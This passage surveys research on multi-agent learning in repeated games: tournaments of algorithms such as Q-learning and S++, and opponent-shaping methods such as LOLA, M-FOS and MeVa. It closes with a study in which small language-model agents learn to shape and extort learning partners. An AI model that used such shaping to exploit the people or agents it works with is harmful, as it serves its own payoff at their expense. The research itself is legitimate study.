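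| Game | Q0 with Q0 | Bully with Q0 | Godfather with Q0 | Q1 with Q1 | Bully with Q1 | Godfather with Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 1.43 | 2.85 | 1.39 | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Chicken | 2.45 | 3.38 | 2.85 | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

Leading a learner doesn't necessarily hurt it. In the assurance game, Bully always cooperates, the Q-learner learns to do the same, and both earn nearly 3. Two Q-learners playing each other often settle on mutual defection.

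In Chicken, by contrast, Bully always defects and the Q-learner learns to give way. The payoffs imply that the learner gets about 1.48 a round, compared with the 2.45 that Q0 averages against a copy of itself. Giving way is still the right response to Bully, because defecting as well would yield only 1.

Godfather's results depend on the learner's memory. In the prisoner's dilemma it gets Q1 to cooperate almost all the time, but it mostly fails with Q0, which can't connect a punishment with the move that caused it. Bully doesn't have this problem, because a learner needs no memory to find out that giving way earns a higher payoff.

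Both leaders rely on the other player adapting. Two Bullies playing chicken would defect forever and get 1 each. Littman and Stone also suggested that some strategy might do better than tit-for-tat against Q0 by teaching it to cooperate, exploiting it for a few rounds and then cooperating again. They thought constructing one would take detailed knowledge of the learner's update rule and parameters. The later M-FOS can search for such a policy without that knowledge by training against the learner.

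*Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* (Meylahn and Janssen, 2021) later made it easier to tell which outcomes Q-learners can settle on. It gave a method for computing every pure-strategy equilibrium between Q-learners that remember one round, and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma and to assurance-type and chicken-type games, where Littman and Stone had only simulations.

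### Eleven algorithms and 600 games

Bully and Godfather faced only two opponents, which was typical. Researchers usually introduced a new algorithm with a theorem and a small experiment against one or two others. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) built a reusable testbed called MALT to compare existing algorithms on a much larger scale.

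They entered eleven algorithms:

- Q-learning without memory, and two versions of minimax-Q, which learns payoffs in a similar way but plays to protect itself against the worst the opponent could do.
- Three gradient methods, GIGA-WoLF, GSA and RVσ(t), which shift probability towards actions that pay well.
- Fictitious play.
- "Determined", a close relative of Bully that picks the one-round equilibrium it likes best and plays its part in it forever.
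- AWESOME and Meta, which switch between simpler strategies, including ones like fictitious play and determined, depending on what the opponent seems to be doing.
- Random moves.

The 600 games came from 13 generators, programs that produce random games of a given type, such as price competition, arms races and wars of attrition. Each player had between two and ten actions, and all payoffs were rescaled to between 0 and 1. Every ordered pair of algorithms played every game once, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, but only the last 10,000 counted, so the scores leave out most of what an algorithm lost while learning.

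Q-learning had the highest average payoff, 0.714, with RVσ(t) just behind at 0.710. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but both were significantly ahead of the other nine algorithms. Random moves averaged 0.480. Q-learning was also the best, or statistically tied for best, on ten of the 13 generators. This surprised Zawadzki and colleagues, who had assumed that algorithms designed for several learners would beat one designed for a single learner.

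Q-learning also did well on measures that other algorithms were designed for. One was regret, meaning how much more an algorithm would have earned by always playing its best single action against the opponent's actual moves. Q-learning had the lowest average regret, 0.008 a round, even though GIGA-WoLF and RVσ(t), unlike Q-learning, are proven no-regret algorithms. Q-learning also earned less than it could have guaranteed itself in only 1.8% of its runs, compared with 28.9% for minimax-Q, which is designed to secure that guarantee. Zawadzki and colleagues suggest that minimax-Q may have had trouble learning the payoffs accurately.

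This kind of regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, so low regret doesn't show that an algorithm influenced a learning opponent well. In one of the generators, the traveler's dilemma, the only equilibrium is among the worst outcomes, and almost every algorithm earned more in the runs where its regret was higher.

Converging to an equilibrium did not guarantee a good payoff either. AWESOME nearly always reached an equilibrium against a copy of itself, but it earned less in those games than against other opponents. Zawadzki and colleagues had programmed it to aim for the first equilibrium their software found, which was often a bad one.

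The main weakness of the experiment is its parameter settings. Zawadzki and colleagues took most of them from earlier papers without tuning them, and acknowledge that some algorithms might have done considerably better with other values. GIGA-WoLF's step sizes, for example, came from an experiment where they had been chosen to produce smooth curves. For RVσ(t), the published settings performed so badly in early trials that Zawadzki and colleagues picked more aggressive ones by hand, and it finished level with Q-learning. It is hard to know how many of the other algorithms would have ranked higher with hand-picked settings.

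### Why Q-learning fell to ninth place

Bouzy and Métivier (2010) ran a tournament in *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games* in which Q-learning came ninth out of twelve. Fictitious play, which had won an earlier tournament run by Airiau, Saha and Sen, came fourth.

Their games had three actions per player and payoffs drawn at random between −9 and 9. Because an algorithm can rank highly by beating weak opponents, they eliminated weak algorithms as the tournament went on. Whenever the last-place algorithm fell clearly behind the next one, they removed it, deleted the payoffs the others had earned against it and ranked the remaining algorithms again. They also removed the last-place algorithm if the ranking had stopped changing.

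M-Qubed won, followed by S and UCB. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2010) introduced M-Qubed, a relative of Q-learning designed to limit its losses while still taking calculated risks. S keeps an aspiration level, repeats an action whose payoff meets it and otherwise switches at random. UCB favours actions that have yielded high rewards, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

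Bouzy and Métivier attribute Q-learning's fall to the different set of opponents. They had left out AWESOME, minimax-Q and several others, partly because Q-learning had beaten them. But the two tournaments also used different versions of Q-learning. Zawadzki and colleagues' version had a learning rate of 0.01 by the time scoring began. Bouzy and Métivier set the rate to 1/t in round t, so after 10,000 rounds a new payoff counted for only a ten-thousandth of the estimate. Such a learner can barely react when its opponent changes, which may explain part of the fall.

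Their next experiments support this explanation. With the learning rate fixed at 0.01, Q-learning finished three places above the original version in the same tournament. When they also let it remember both players' last moves and extended the matches to a million rounds, it won, ahead of M-Qubed. So "Q-learning" came ninth in one of their tournaments and first in another, with different opponents, match lengths and settings.

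The version that won the tournament wasn't the best in self-play. In the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged 2.5 against a copy of itself, while M-Qubed and S both reached 3.0, the payoff for full cooperation. Rankings also depended on the type of game. EXP3 came first in zero-sum games and in games where the players' payoffs were identical, but only sixth when payoffs were drawn independently.

### Twenty-five algorithms and six rankings

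Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) made the most thorough of these comparisons in *Cooperating with machines*. They tested 25 algorithms on 144 types of two-player, two-action game. These games cover every way two players can rank the four outcomes without ties. Some of the algorithms were learners and others were fixed strategies, including Bully and a version of Godfather. Matches lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

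Crandall and colleagues ranked the algorithms in six ways. The round-robin average is the mean payoff over all games and partners. The "best score" is the percentage of partners against which an algorithm earned more than any other algorithm. This measure is useful to someone who knows the partner in advance. The worst-case score is an algorithm's lowest result relative to the others. The other three measure how well an algorithm does as the population changes, in an evolutionary simulation and two kinds of elimination tournament. The table shows how seven of the algorithms ranked on two of the measures.

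| Algorithm | Round robin, 100 rounds | Round robin, 1,000 | Round robin, 50,000 | Worst case, 100 rounds | Worst case, 1,000 | Worst case, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Fictitious play | 2 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| M-Qubed | 14 | 20 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 5 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| EXP3 | 19 | 23 | 11 | 16 | 23 | 6 |
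| Godfather | 11 | 14 | 22 | 11 | 16 | 23 |

These results help reconcile the earlier tournaments. M-Qubed and Q-learning do reasonably well when they have 50,000 rounds to learn, and Bouzy and Métivier's matches were at least twice that long. Over 1,000 rounds, M-Qubed came 20th. Fictitious play shows nearly the opposite pattern, finding a decent response quickly but doing relatively worse as slower learners improve.

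S++ came first or second in all 18 rankings. It starts with a set of ready-made strategies, which Crandall and colleagues call experts. Some propose a fair compromise and punish a partner who rejects it, others try to bully, and one is itself a simple learner. S++ estimates the highest payoff ρⱼ that each expert j could achieve, and considers only those for which ρⱼ ≥ α, where α is its current aspiration level. It follows one of these for m rounds and then updates its aspiration,

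α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R,

where R is its average payoff over those rounds and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Disappointing payoffs lower the aspiration, which lets in experts with more modest plans.

In chicken, two copies of S++ first try to bully each other, then turn to fair cooperation when that fails. S++ learns to give way to Bully, but it teaches MBRL-2, a learner that models its opponent, to accept being bullied. S++ had the best overall record, and it earned some of its points by exploiting learners that give in.

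S++'s success in the tournament was a poor guide to how it would do with people, a kind of partner the tournament didn't include. In four games that S++ played with human partners, the two cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people did no better with each other. Crandall and colleagues then created S#, a version that could exchange simple messages. Across three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between S# and people. A later study, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, points out that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them.

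### Why stubborn programs score well

Bully, an algorithm that never adapts to its partner, tied for first in Crandall and colleagues' longest round robin. It could do so because most of the other entrants did adapt. Longer matches gave them more time to learn to give way, and Bully's rank rose from third to first as the matches lengthened.

Over the same range of match lengths, Bully's worst-case rank fell from 7th to 20th, probably because some partners never give way and a longer match gives Bully's rivals more time to find a better response to those partners. The few matches that go badly have little effect on an average over 25 partners, so a user who looked only at the round robin could miss them. In Bouzy and Métivier's tournaments, Bully came third when the players' interests were identical and tenth out of twelve when they were opposed.

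Zawadzki and colleagues analysed their table of average payoffs as a meta-game, using the bootstrap to produce 10,000 versions of the table. In 90.2% of them, the only equilibrium without randomisation was for both players to choose Q-learning. In the other 9.8%, one player chose Q-learning and the other chose determined. When they analysed each type of game separately, both players choosing determined was an equilibrium for seven of the 13 types, more than for any other algorithm. This was partly because many of the games had one equilibrium that suited both players, so two players using this stubborn algorithm would seldom clash.

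Q-learning's high average is also a poor guide to choosing an algorithm against a known opponent. Determined was the only best response to RVσ(t). The three gradient methods did best against AWESOME, and Q-learning wasn't among the leaders.

An average also counts only an algorithm's own payoff, not its partner's. In both the assurance game and chicken, Bully earns more against a Q-learner than another Q-learner would, so a ranking by average payoff rewards it for both. But its partner gains in the assurance game and loses about a point a round in chicken.

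## What happens when naive learners, LOLA and model-free opponent shaping are paired?

Bully and Godfather steer a learning partner with fixed rules, and someone had to work out in advance how the partner would respond. Foerster and colleagues wanted a learner that could discover on its own how to influence its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, they paired LOLA with a naive learner, with another LOLA learner and with second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. All the learners had exact gradients. The table gives the average payoffs per round, with the row player's first.

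| | Naive learner | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

Two naive learners end up close to permanent mutual defection, which gives each a payoff of −2. Two LOLA learners get close to −1 each, the payoff for mutual cooperation, usually by learning tit-for-tat. When LOLA plays against a naive learner, LOLA gets the higher payoff, but the naive learner still does better than it would against another naive learner.

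In the meta-game where each player chooses between naive learning and LOLA, LOLA strictly dominates. Against a naive learner, LOLA earns −1.28 and naive learning earns −1.99. Against LOLA, LOLA earns −1.04 and naive learning earns −1.54. When both players choose LOLA, each gets the highest payoff in the table. This differs from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who both make the dominant choice do worse than if they had both cooperated.

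Foerster and colleagues argue for dominance slightly differently, noting that LOLA earns more against LOLA than against a naive learner. That only shows that a LOLA user benefits when the partner also switches to LOLA. Whether the LOLA user should switch to naive learning depends on comparing the −1.04 earned by staying with LOLA to the −1.54 earned by switching, and this comparison also supports dominance.

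Second-order LOLA does no better against LOLA, earning −1.17 where LOLA itself would earn −1.04, so two LOLA learners are in equilibrium among the three rules. Two second-order learners may be another equilibrium. The table has no entry for that pairing, but if each earned more than −1.14, neither would gain by switching.

Foerster and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that a pair of LOLA learners is stable among local, gradient-based rules, which improve a policy by small steps. They also warn that an opponent using global search, which tries very different strategies instead of gradually improving one, might exploit LOLA just as LOLA exploits naive learners.

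### LOLA's round robin

LOLA also played a round robin against four older learners, with 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds for each pair. The older learners used parameter settings from the literature:

- Q-learning.
- Joint-action learning, a form of Q-learning that estimates a value for each combination of its own and its opponent's actions.
- Policy hill-climbing (PHC), which gradually shifts a randomised policy towards the action with the highest estimated value.
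- WoLF, or "Win or Learn Fast", which changes its policy slowly when it is winning and quickly when it is losing.

LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies. The matching pennies result would be expected if LOLA learned to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, as it does against a copy of itself. A player who does this averages zero against any opponent, and the average over all players in a zero-sum round robin is also zero.

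Foerster and colleagues take the result in the prisoner's dilemma as a sign that LOLA shaped the other learners. The averages alone can't confirm this, because Bully also had a high average while helping some of its partners and hurting others. Without the payoffs for each pairing, it isn't clear which of the four learners LOLA led to cooperate, or what they earned by cooperating.

### M-FOS against the others

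Five years later, Lu and colleagues ran the kind of search that Foerster and colleagues had warned about. Their genetic algorithm compared 2,048 candidate meta-policies in each generation and made large random changes to the best one. The table below gives their main results for the prisoner's dilemma. Each entry is the row learner's average payoff over 100 updates.

| | Against NL | Against LOLA | Against M-MAML | Against M-FOS |
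|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.28 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.04 | −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.15 | −1.17 | −1.86 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −0.73 | −0.67 | −1.01 |

M-FOS is the only learner that ever scores above −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and it does so against every opponent except itself. It averages −0.73 against LOLA, while LOLA gets −2.09, slightly less than permanent mutual defection would give.

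This overturned the impression that LOLA was hard to exploit. A LOLA user whose partner also uses LOLA earns −1.09, and could earn 0.36 more by switching to M-FOS. The narrower claim about local, gradient-based rules may still hold, because a genetic algorithm is neither local nor gradient-based. LOLA's weakness probably comes from its model of the opponent. It adjusts its policy to influence an opponent that takes a small naive step, but M-FOS can jump to any policy.

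Against the naive learner, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner has become cooperative enough. It then alternates between an extortionate policy and plain defection, and the naive learner's policy oscillates in response. LOLA earns only −1.30 against the same opponent, even though it has an exact model of how a naive learner updates. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because LOLA looks only one update ahead.

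To see how much M-FOS gains from the naive learner's slowness, Lu and colleagues also trained it against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a policy close to zero-determinant extortion. An extortioner with χ = 3 earns about the same from a partner who always cooperates. M-FOS therefore earns only 0.20 a round more from a naive learner than from an opponent that responds almost perfectly, so most of its profit doesn't depend on a slow partner.

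M-MAML learned starting policies close to tit-for-tat, which worked well against every opponent except M-FOS. Two M-FOS agents also mostly arrived at tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01 each.

### Solving the table

M-FOS has the highest payoff in every column, so it strictly dominates the other three learners, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose it. Each player then gets −1.01, which is close to the payoff for full cooperation and higher than any other learner gets against a copy of itself.

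The next table gives both scores that Li and Wellman describe, calculated from Lu and colleagues' results. The uniform score includes each learner's payoff against itself. The last two columns show how the NE-regret changes when M-FOS is trained only with PPO, and when M-FOS is left out.

| Learner | Uniform score | NE-regret | NE-regret, M-FOS trained with PPO only | NE-regret, without M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
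| M-FOS | −0.73 | 0 | 0 | – |
| M-MAML | −1.36 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| LOLA | −1.38 | 1.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| NL | −1.73 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.43 |

Without M-FOS, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose LOLA. LOLA dominates naive learning, and once naive learning is eliminated, it dominates M-MAML too. Adding M-FOS raises LOLA's NE-regret from 0 to 1.08, almost as high as the naive learner's, and moves LOLA's uniform score from above M-MAML's to below it. Both changes are due entirely to the new opponent, since LOLA plays the other learners exactly as before.

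The PPO column shows how much the results depend on the genetic algorithm. With PPO, M-FOS earned −1.03 against LOLA, which earned −1.02. A LOLA user would still gain 0.06 by switching to M-FOS, but the partner would gain 0.07, so the switch wouldn't exploit the partner. M-FOS remains dominant, but its lead over LOLA against an M-FOS opponent is only 0.01, and the table gives no standard errors, so it's unclear whether the difference is real. Cooijmans and colleagues later ran Lu and colleagues' code and found that both players earned −1.02 when M-FOS met LOLA.

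M-FOS had trained against each opponent beforehand, which also makes its dominance less surprising. In principle, a meta-policy that takes both players' policies as input could reproduce naive learning or LOLA exactly, so with perfect training it would never do worse than either. It can't reproduce M-MAML's choice of starting policy, which is why M-MAML did better than the standard M-FOS against LOLA in chicken. The NL, LOLA and M-MAML columns therefore show how much there was to gain from each opponent and whether training achieved that gain.

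Training of this kind doesn't guarantee that M-FOS will cooperate with itself. Two agents that can each exploit a learner might just as well have ended up defecting against each other. Lu and colleagues reached −1.01 with a training schedule that began with naive partners, and a different schedule might have produced a different result. The table also doesn't include a new M-FOS agent trained against a finished one. The new agent might find a way to exploit the finished one, in which case two M-FOS agents would not be in equilibrium.

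### A far-sighted learner that takes small steps

M-FOS differs from LOLA in two ways, since it looks many updates ahead and can change its policy abruptly. The method that Cooijmans and colleagues propose in *Meta-Value Learning*, called MeVa, looks far ahead but still changes its policy gradually. It judges a pair of policies by what player 1 will earn over all the learning still to come:

W₁(θ₁, θ₂) = V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + γ W₁(θ₁′, θ₂′).

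Here θ₁′ and θ₂′ are the policies after both players' next updates, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later returns. MeVa then climbs the gradient of W₁ instead of V₁:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁W₁(θ₁, θ₂).

With γ = 0, this is naive learning. Otherwise W₁ is hard to calculate, because it depends on the updates, and MeVa's own updates depend on W₁. Cooijmans and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate W₁ from practice matches with the actual opponent. Unlike LOLA, this method does not assume that the opponent learns naively, and it accounts for MeVa's own future learning.

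In one simple game, each player chooses a number, and there are two stable outcomes, one of which both players prefer. Naive learners converge to whichever is closer to their starting point. LOLA reaches the better outcome from only slightly more starting points than naive learning does. MeVa, which takes a longer view, reaches it from every starting point that Cooijmans and colleagues tried when γ is above 0.9.

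In the prisoner's dilemma, ten MeVa models were trained for each type of opponent, and the matches used γ = 0.95. Each pairing covered 1,024 pairs of starting policies and 300 updates. The table gives the row learner's average payoff, with standard errors of at most 0.02.

| | Against NL | Against LOLA | Against M-MAML | Against MeVa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL | −1.99 | −1.38 | −1.52 | −2.00 |
| LOLA | −1.36 | −1.04 | −0.97 | −1.03 |
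| M-MAML | −1.40 | −1.29 | −1.22 | −1.99 |
| MeVa | −0.55 | −1.15 | −0.53 | −1.05 |

MeVa earns nearly as much from a naive learner as M-FOS does in Lu and colleagues' table, so a learner doesn't need abrupt policy changes to exploit a naive partner. MeVa adopts an extortionate policy almost at once, which leads the naive learner to cooperate, and then keeps adjusting the policy to get as much as it can. It can also win in matching pennies, where extortion is impossible, averaging 0.24 against the naive learner and 0.30 against LOLA.

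In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA does slightly better than MeVa when the two are paired, earning −1.03 to MeVa's −1.15. MeVa had trained against LOLA, but a second copy of LOLA would have earned more in its place, at −1.04. Training against a particular opponent evidently doesn't ensure a best response to it.

The only equilibrium in this table is for both players to choose LOLA, although MeVa has by far the highest uniform score, −0.82 compared with −1.10 for LOLA. MeVa's high average comes from exploiting NL and M-MAML, which a rational player would never choose because LOLA earns more than either of them in every column. Without those two, LOLA also earns more than MeVa, by 0.11 against LOLA and by 0.02 against MeVa. MeVa therefore has an NE-regret of 0.11.

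Cooijmans and colleagues didn't play MeVa against M-FOS. Both methods need to practise against their opponent before the match, so they would have to train together, and the researchers didn't see how to do that fairly. If one finished first, for example, the other could prepare for a fixed meta-policy. Any table with several learners of this kind has the same problem.

### A stricter standard for a stable choice

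LOLA was a stable choice in the 2017 table, but not after Lu and colleagues added M-FOS. It was stable again in the table with MeVa. An equilibrium of a table means only that no player gains by switching to another rule in that table. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, set out their much stricter standard, the learning equilibrium, and added a requirement of speed. They argue that agents with different designers can't be expected to use the same algorithm.

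The players begin without knowing which game they are playing, only that it belongs to some class, such as all two-player games with k actions each. Two learning algorithms form an efficient learning equilibrium if, for any small numbers ε and δ, there is a number of rounds T after which both of these conditions hold in every game of the class:

- If both players follow their algorithms, each averages at least what a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game would pay, minus ε.
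- A player who deviates averages at most ε more than by following the algorithm, except with probability δ or less.

T may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and k. This rules out algorithms that take an exponentially long time to learn or to make a deviation unprofitable.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such a pair exists when the players can see each other's actions and payoffs. The players first try every combination of actions to learn the payoffs. They then calculate a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game and play it from then on. If one player deviates, the other instead tries to minimise the deviator's payoff. It may have to do this before it knows all the payoffs, so it makes optimistic assumptions about untried combinations and corrects them as it plays.

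Meeting this standard doesn't ensure a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players would spend four rounds trying each combination of actions and then defect forever, earning −2 each per round. Two M-FOS agents earn slightly less than −1 each per round. Brafman and Tennenholtz also define a Pareto version, in which the algorithms must maximise the two players' total payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. The players may pay each other to make this worthwhile. Algorithms that meet this version also exist when players can see each other's actions and payoffs.

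Neither version is always possible when players can see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. The proof uses the two games below, with player 1's payoff first.

| Moves | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose their first action | 6, 0 | 6, 9 |
| Player 1 first, player 2 second | 0, 100 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 second, player 2 first | 5, −100 | 5, 11 |
| Both choose their second action | 1, 500 | 1, 10 |

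Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so player 1 can only tell which game it is playing from how player 2 behaves. In game 1, the only equilibrium is for both to choose their second action, and in game 2 it is for both to choose their first. Because player 1 learns from player 2's behaviour, player 2 can exploit player 1 in game 2 by behaving as its own algorithm would in game 1. Player 1 then learns to choose the second action, and player 2 earns 10 instead of 9, while player 1 earns 1 instead of 6.

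A payoff table can show that a pair of learners is not a learning equilibrium, because one profitable deviation in one game is enough. If M-FOS really does earn −0.73 against LOLA, the prisoner's dilemma alone rules out a pair of LOLA learners. No table can show that a pair is an equilibrium, because that would take a proof covering every possible deviation and every game in the class. Lu and colleagues tested four rules in three matrix games. Their learners also had more information than Brafman and Tennenholtz allow, since LOLA and M-FOS could see the opponent's exact probabilities of cooperating. The payoffs also leave out the time M-FOS spent training before the match, so we can't tell from them whether it learns fast enough.

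Ashlagi and colleagues also require the algorithms to remain in equilibrium even if the players fail to follow them for a while. This matters for algorithms that rely on punishment. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm, the punishment never ends, so a single mistake could ruin the rest of the match.

An experimenter can still look for deviations that aren't in the table. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* does this for policies by calculating the best response to each one. Tit-for-tat passes this test because the best response to it is to cooperate, while a policy that always cooperates is easy to exploit. The calculation works because the policy is fixed. When the opponent is a learning rule, training M-FOS against it is a rough substitute, but failing to find a profitable deviation this way is only weak evidence that none exists. If Lu and colleagues had used only PPO, their results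 for the prisoner's dilemma would have given no sign that M-FOS could exploit LOLA.

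## What harm to a learning partner does the table show that other tests hide?

A player choosing a learner only needs to compare the learners' own payoffs. But each match also gives the partner a payoff, so the table can also show whether a learner succeeds at its partner's expense.

### Measuring harm

One way to measure harm is to compare what a partner earns with the learner under test to what it earns with some reference partner. If U(j, i) is learner j's average return when paired with learner i, the effect of tested learner i on partner j, relative to reference r, is

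H(i, j; r) = U(j, i) − U(j, r).

A negative value means the partner is worse off with the tested learner. A convenient reference is a copy of the partner, since the self-play scores are already on the table's diagonal. The naive learner earns −1.98 with a copy of itself and −2.14 with M-FOS, a loss of 0.16 a round. With M-FOS, LOLA falls from −1.09 to −2.09, a loss of 1.00, and M-MAML from −1.17 to −1.86, a loss of 0.69. The next table gives the effects for all pairings in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

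| Partner | Effect of NL | Effect of LOLA | Effect of M-MAML | Effect of M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL | 0 | +0.46 | +0.70 | −0.16 |
| LOLA | −0.21 | 0 | +0.05 | −1.00 |
| M-MAML | −0.08 | +0.02 | 0 | −0.69 |
| M-FOS | +0.50 | +0.28 | +0.34 | 0 |

A learner can earn more than its partner without harming it. When LOLA plays a naive learner, LOLA earns −1.30 and the naive learner earns −1.52. The naive learner earns less, −1.98, when it plays a copy of itself, so playing LOLA benefits it by 0.46. The benefit was almost the same, 0.45, in the earlier experiment by Foerster and colleagues.

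The gap between the two scores is also a poor guide to the size of the harm. M-FOS outscores the naive learner by 1.63 and LOLA by 1.36, yet it lowers LOLA's score about six times as much as the naive learner's. Two naive learners already score so badly together that M-FOS can lower a naive learner's score only slightly.

Adding the two players' payoffs would hide the naive learner's loss. M-FOS and a naive learner earn a total of −2.65, compared with −3.96 for two naive learners. By this measure, replacing one naive learner with M-FOS is a large improvement, even though the remaining naive learner earns less.

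### How the reference changes the verdict

The next table compares the effect of M-FOS on each partner using four references, including the payoffs of mutual defection (−2) and mutual cooperation (−1).

| Partner | Copy of itself | Naive learner | Mutual defection | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.14 | −1.14 |
| LOLA | −1.00 | −0.79 | −0.09 | −1.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.69 | −0.61 | +0.14 | −0.86 |

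M-FOS harms LOLA most when harm is measured against self-play, but harms the naive learner most when it is measured against mutual cooperation. Compared with mutual defection, M-FOS even benefits M-MAML.

Mutual cooperation is a very demanding reference point. The naive learner falls 0.52 short of it against LOLA and 0.98 short even against a second naive learner. These gaps reflect how far a pair is from cooperating more than what one learner does to the other.

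Self-play has the opposite problem when a learner does unusually well or badly with a copy of itself. In the first table, the naive learner appears to harm LOLA by 0.21 only because two LOLA learners cooperate so well. LOLA still gets the higher score when it plays the naive learner.

Chicken gives a more extreme example. Two LOLA learners both tend to drive straight, and they averaged −85.96 in Lu and colleagues' experiment. When M-FOS could choose its starting policy, it earned 0.5 against LOLA, and LOLA earned −1.5. That is more than 84 points better than LOLA's self-play score, but 2.44 worse than the 0.94 it earns against a naive learner. Cooijmans and colleagues found an average of only −1.64 for two LOLA learners in the same game, so the self-play baseline is also unstable.

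The most useful reference is usually the learner the partner would otherwise have met. Someone thinking of replacing a naive learner with M-FOS should compare what partners earn with each. If the partners are also naive learners, this is the same as the self-play comparison.

A learner can also help its partner in one game and harm it in another. LOLA helps the naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Lu and colleagues' chicken experiment, the naive learner averaged −0.97 against LOLA, compared with about zero against a copy of itself.

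### What self-play and equilibrium leave out

In self-play, M-FOS looks like the most cooperative of the four learners, averaging −1.01 with a copy of itself, compared with −1.09 for LOLA, −1.17 for M-MAML and −1.98 for the naive learner. An evaluator who ran only self-play would therefore prefer M-FOS, the only one of the four that seriously harms other kinds of partner.

Solving the meta-game gives the same favourable impression, because both players choose M-FOS at the only equilibrium and again receive −1.01 each. The harm appears in the cells where M-FOS meets a different learner. Equilibrium analysis gives those pairings no weight, on the assumption that nobody would choose the other learner.

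NE-regret uses one of these payoffs, LOLA's −2.09 against M-FOS, but treats the loss as a result of choosing LOLA. A second M-FOS agent would earn −1.01 in LOLA's place, so LOLA's NE-regret is 1.08. The same −2.09 is 1.00 below what LOLA earns in self-play. A reader of the regret score would conclude that LOLA is a poor choice against M-FOS, without learning that M-FOS is a bad partner for LOLA.

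### Why a frozen opponent hides the harm

Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma usually end up always defecting. Suppose an evaluator freezes one of them at that point and uses it to test M-FOS. If M-FOS cooperates in a fraction c of the rounds, the payoffs are

M-FOS: −2 − c, frozen partner: −2 + 2c.

M-FOS can't earn more than −2 against the frozen partner, so this test could never produce the −0.51 it earns against a naive learner. The frozen partner can't earn less than −2. The best response to it is to defect every time, which a naive learner would also find, so the test would give M-FOS and the naive learner the same score.

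Freezing the partner earlier can create the opposite impression. If the frozen policy cooperates at random in half of the rounds, a player who always defects earns −1, while the partner earns −2.5. Always defecting takes no skill at influencing a learner, yet the result looks like severe exploitation. A partner that was still learning would soon stop cooperating.

The result also depends on whom the partner trained with before the freeze. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this kind of influence between small language models. They adapted M-FOS into ShapeLLM, in which the shaping model reads a running summary of past moves and updates only after its partner has updated several times. As a baseline, they trained two naive learners together. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table compares the partner's average payoff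 per round in the two conditions. The payoff scales differ from those used by Lu and colleagues.

| Game | Partner, with a naive learner | Partner, with the shaper | Effect on partner | Shaper's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 3.96 |
| Matching pennies | 0.03 | −0.99 | −1.02 | 0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 1.01 | −0.99 | 2.98 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | +2.66 | 3.96 |

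Here the harm remains visible after training because the partner learned its policy while playing the shaper. In the prisoner's dilemma, it still cooperates with the shaper, which nearly always defects, and earns far less than the payoff of 1 it could guarantee itself by defecting. A partner taken from the naive baseline would not show this harm. But these scores don't show how much the partner lost during training, or whether it would recover if it kept learning with another player.

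Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the advantage came only from seeing more information. Giving one naive learner a summary of the past moves did not produce the same effect. The shaper also succeeded against partners that started out cooperating about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, though it had to cooperate longer with the least cooperative ones before exploiting them.

In chicken, two naive learners always settled on one going straight and the other swerving, but which player got the better role varied between runs. The partner's baseline of 2.00 therefore averages good and bad outcomes. The shaper always left the partner with the worse role, which lowered its average payoff by 0.99, but in some runs the partner would have done just as badly without the shaper.

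A network with frozen weights can also learn, in the sense of adapting its play during a game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that see the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. After practising against many random memory-one policies, an agent could work out during a single game which policy it faced and adapt to it. Weis and colleagues then froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting how it adapted during the game.

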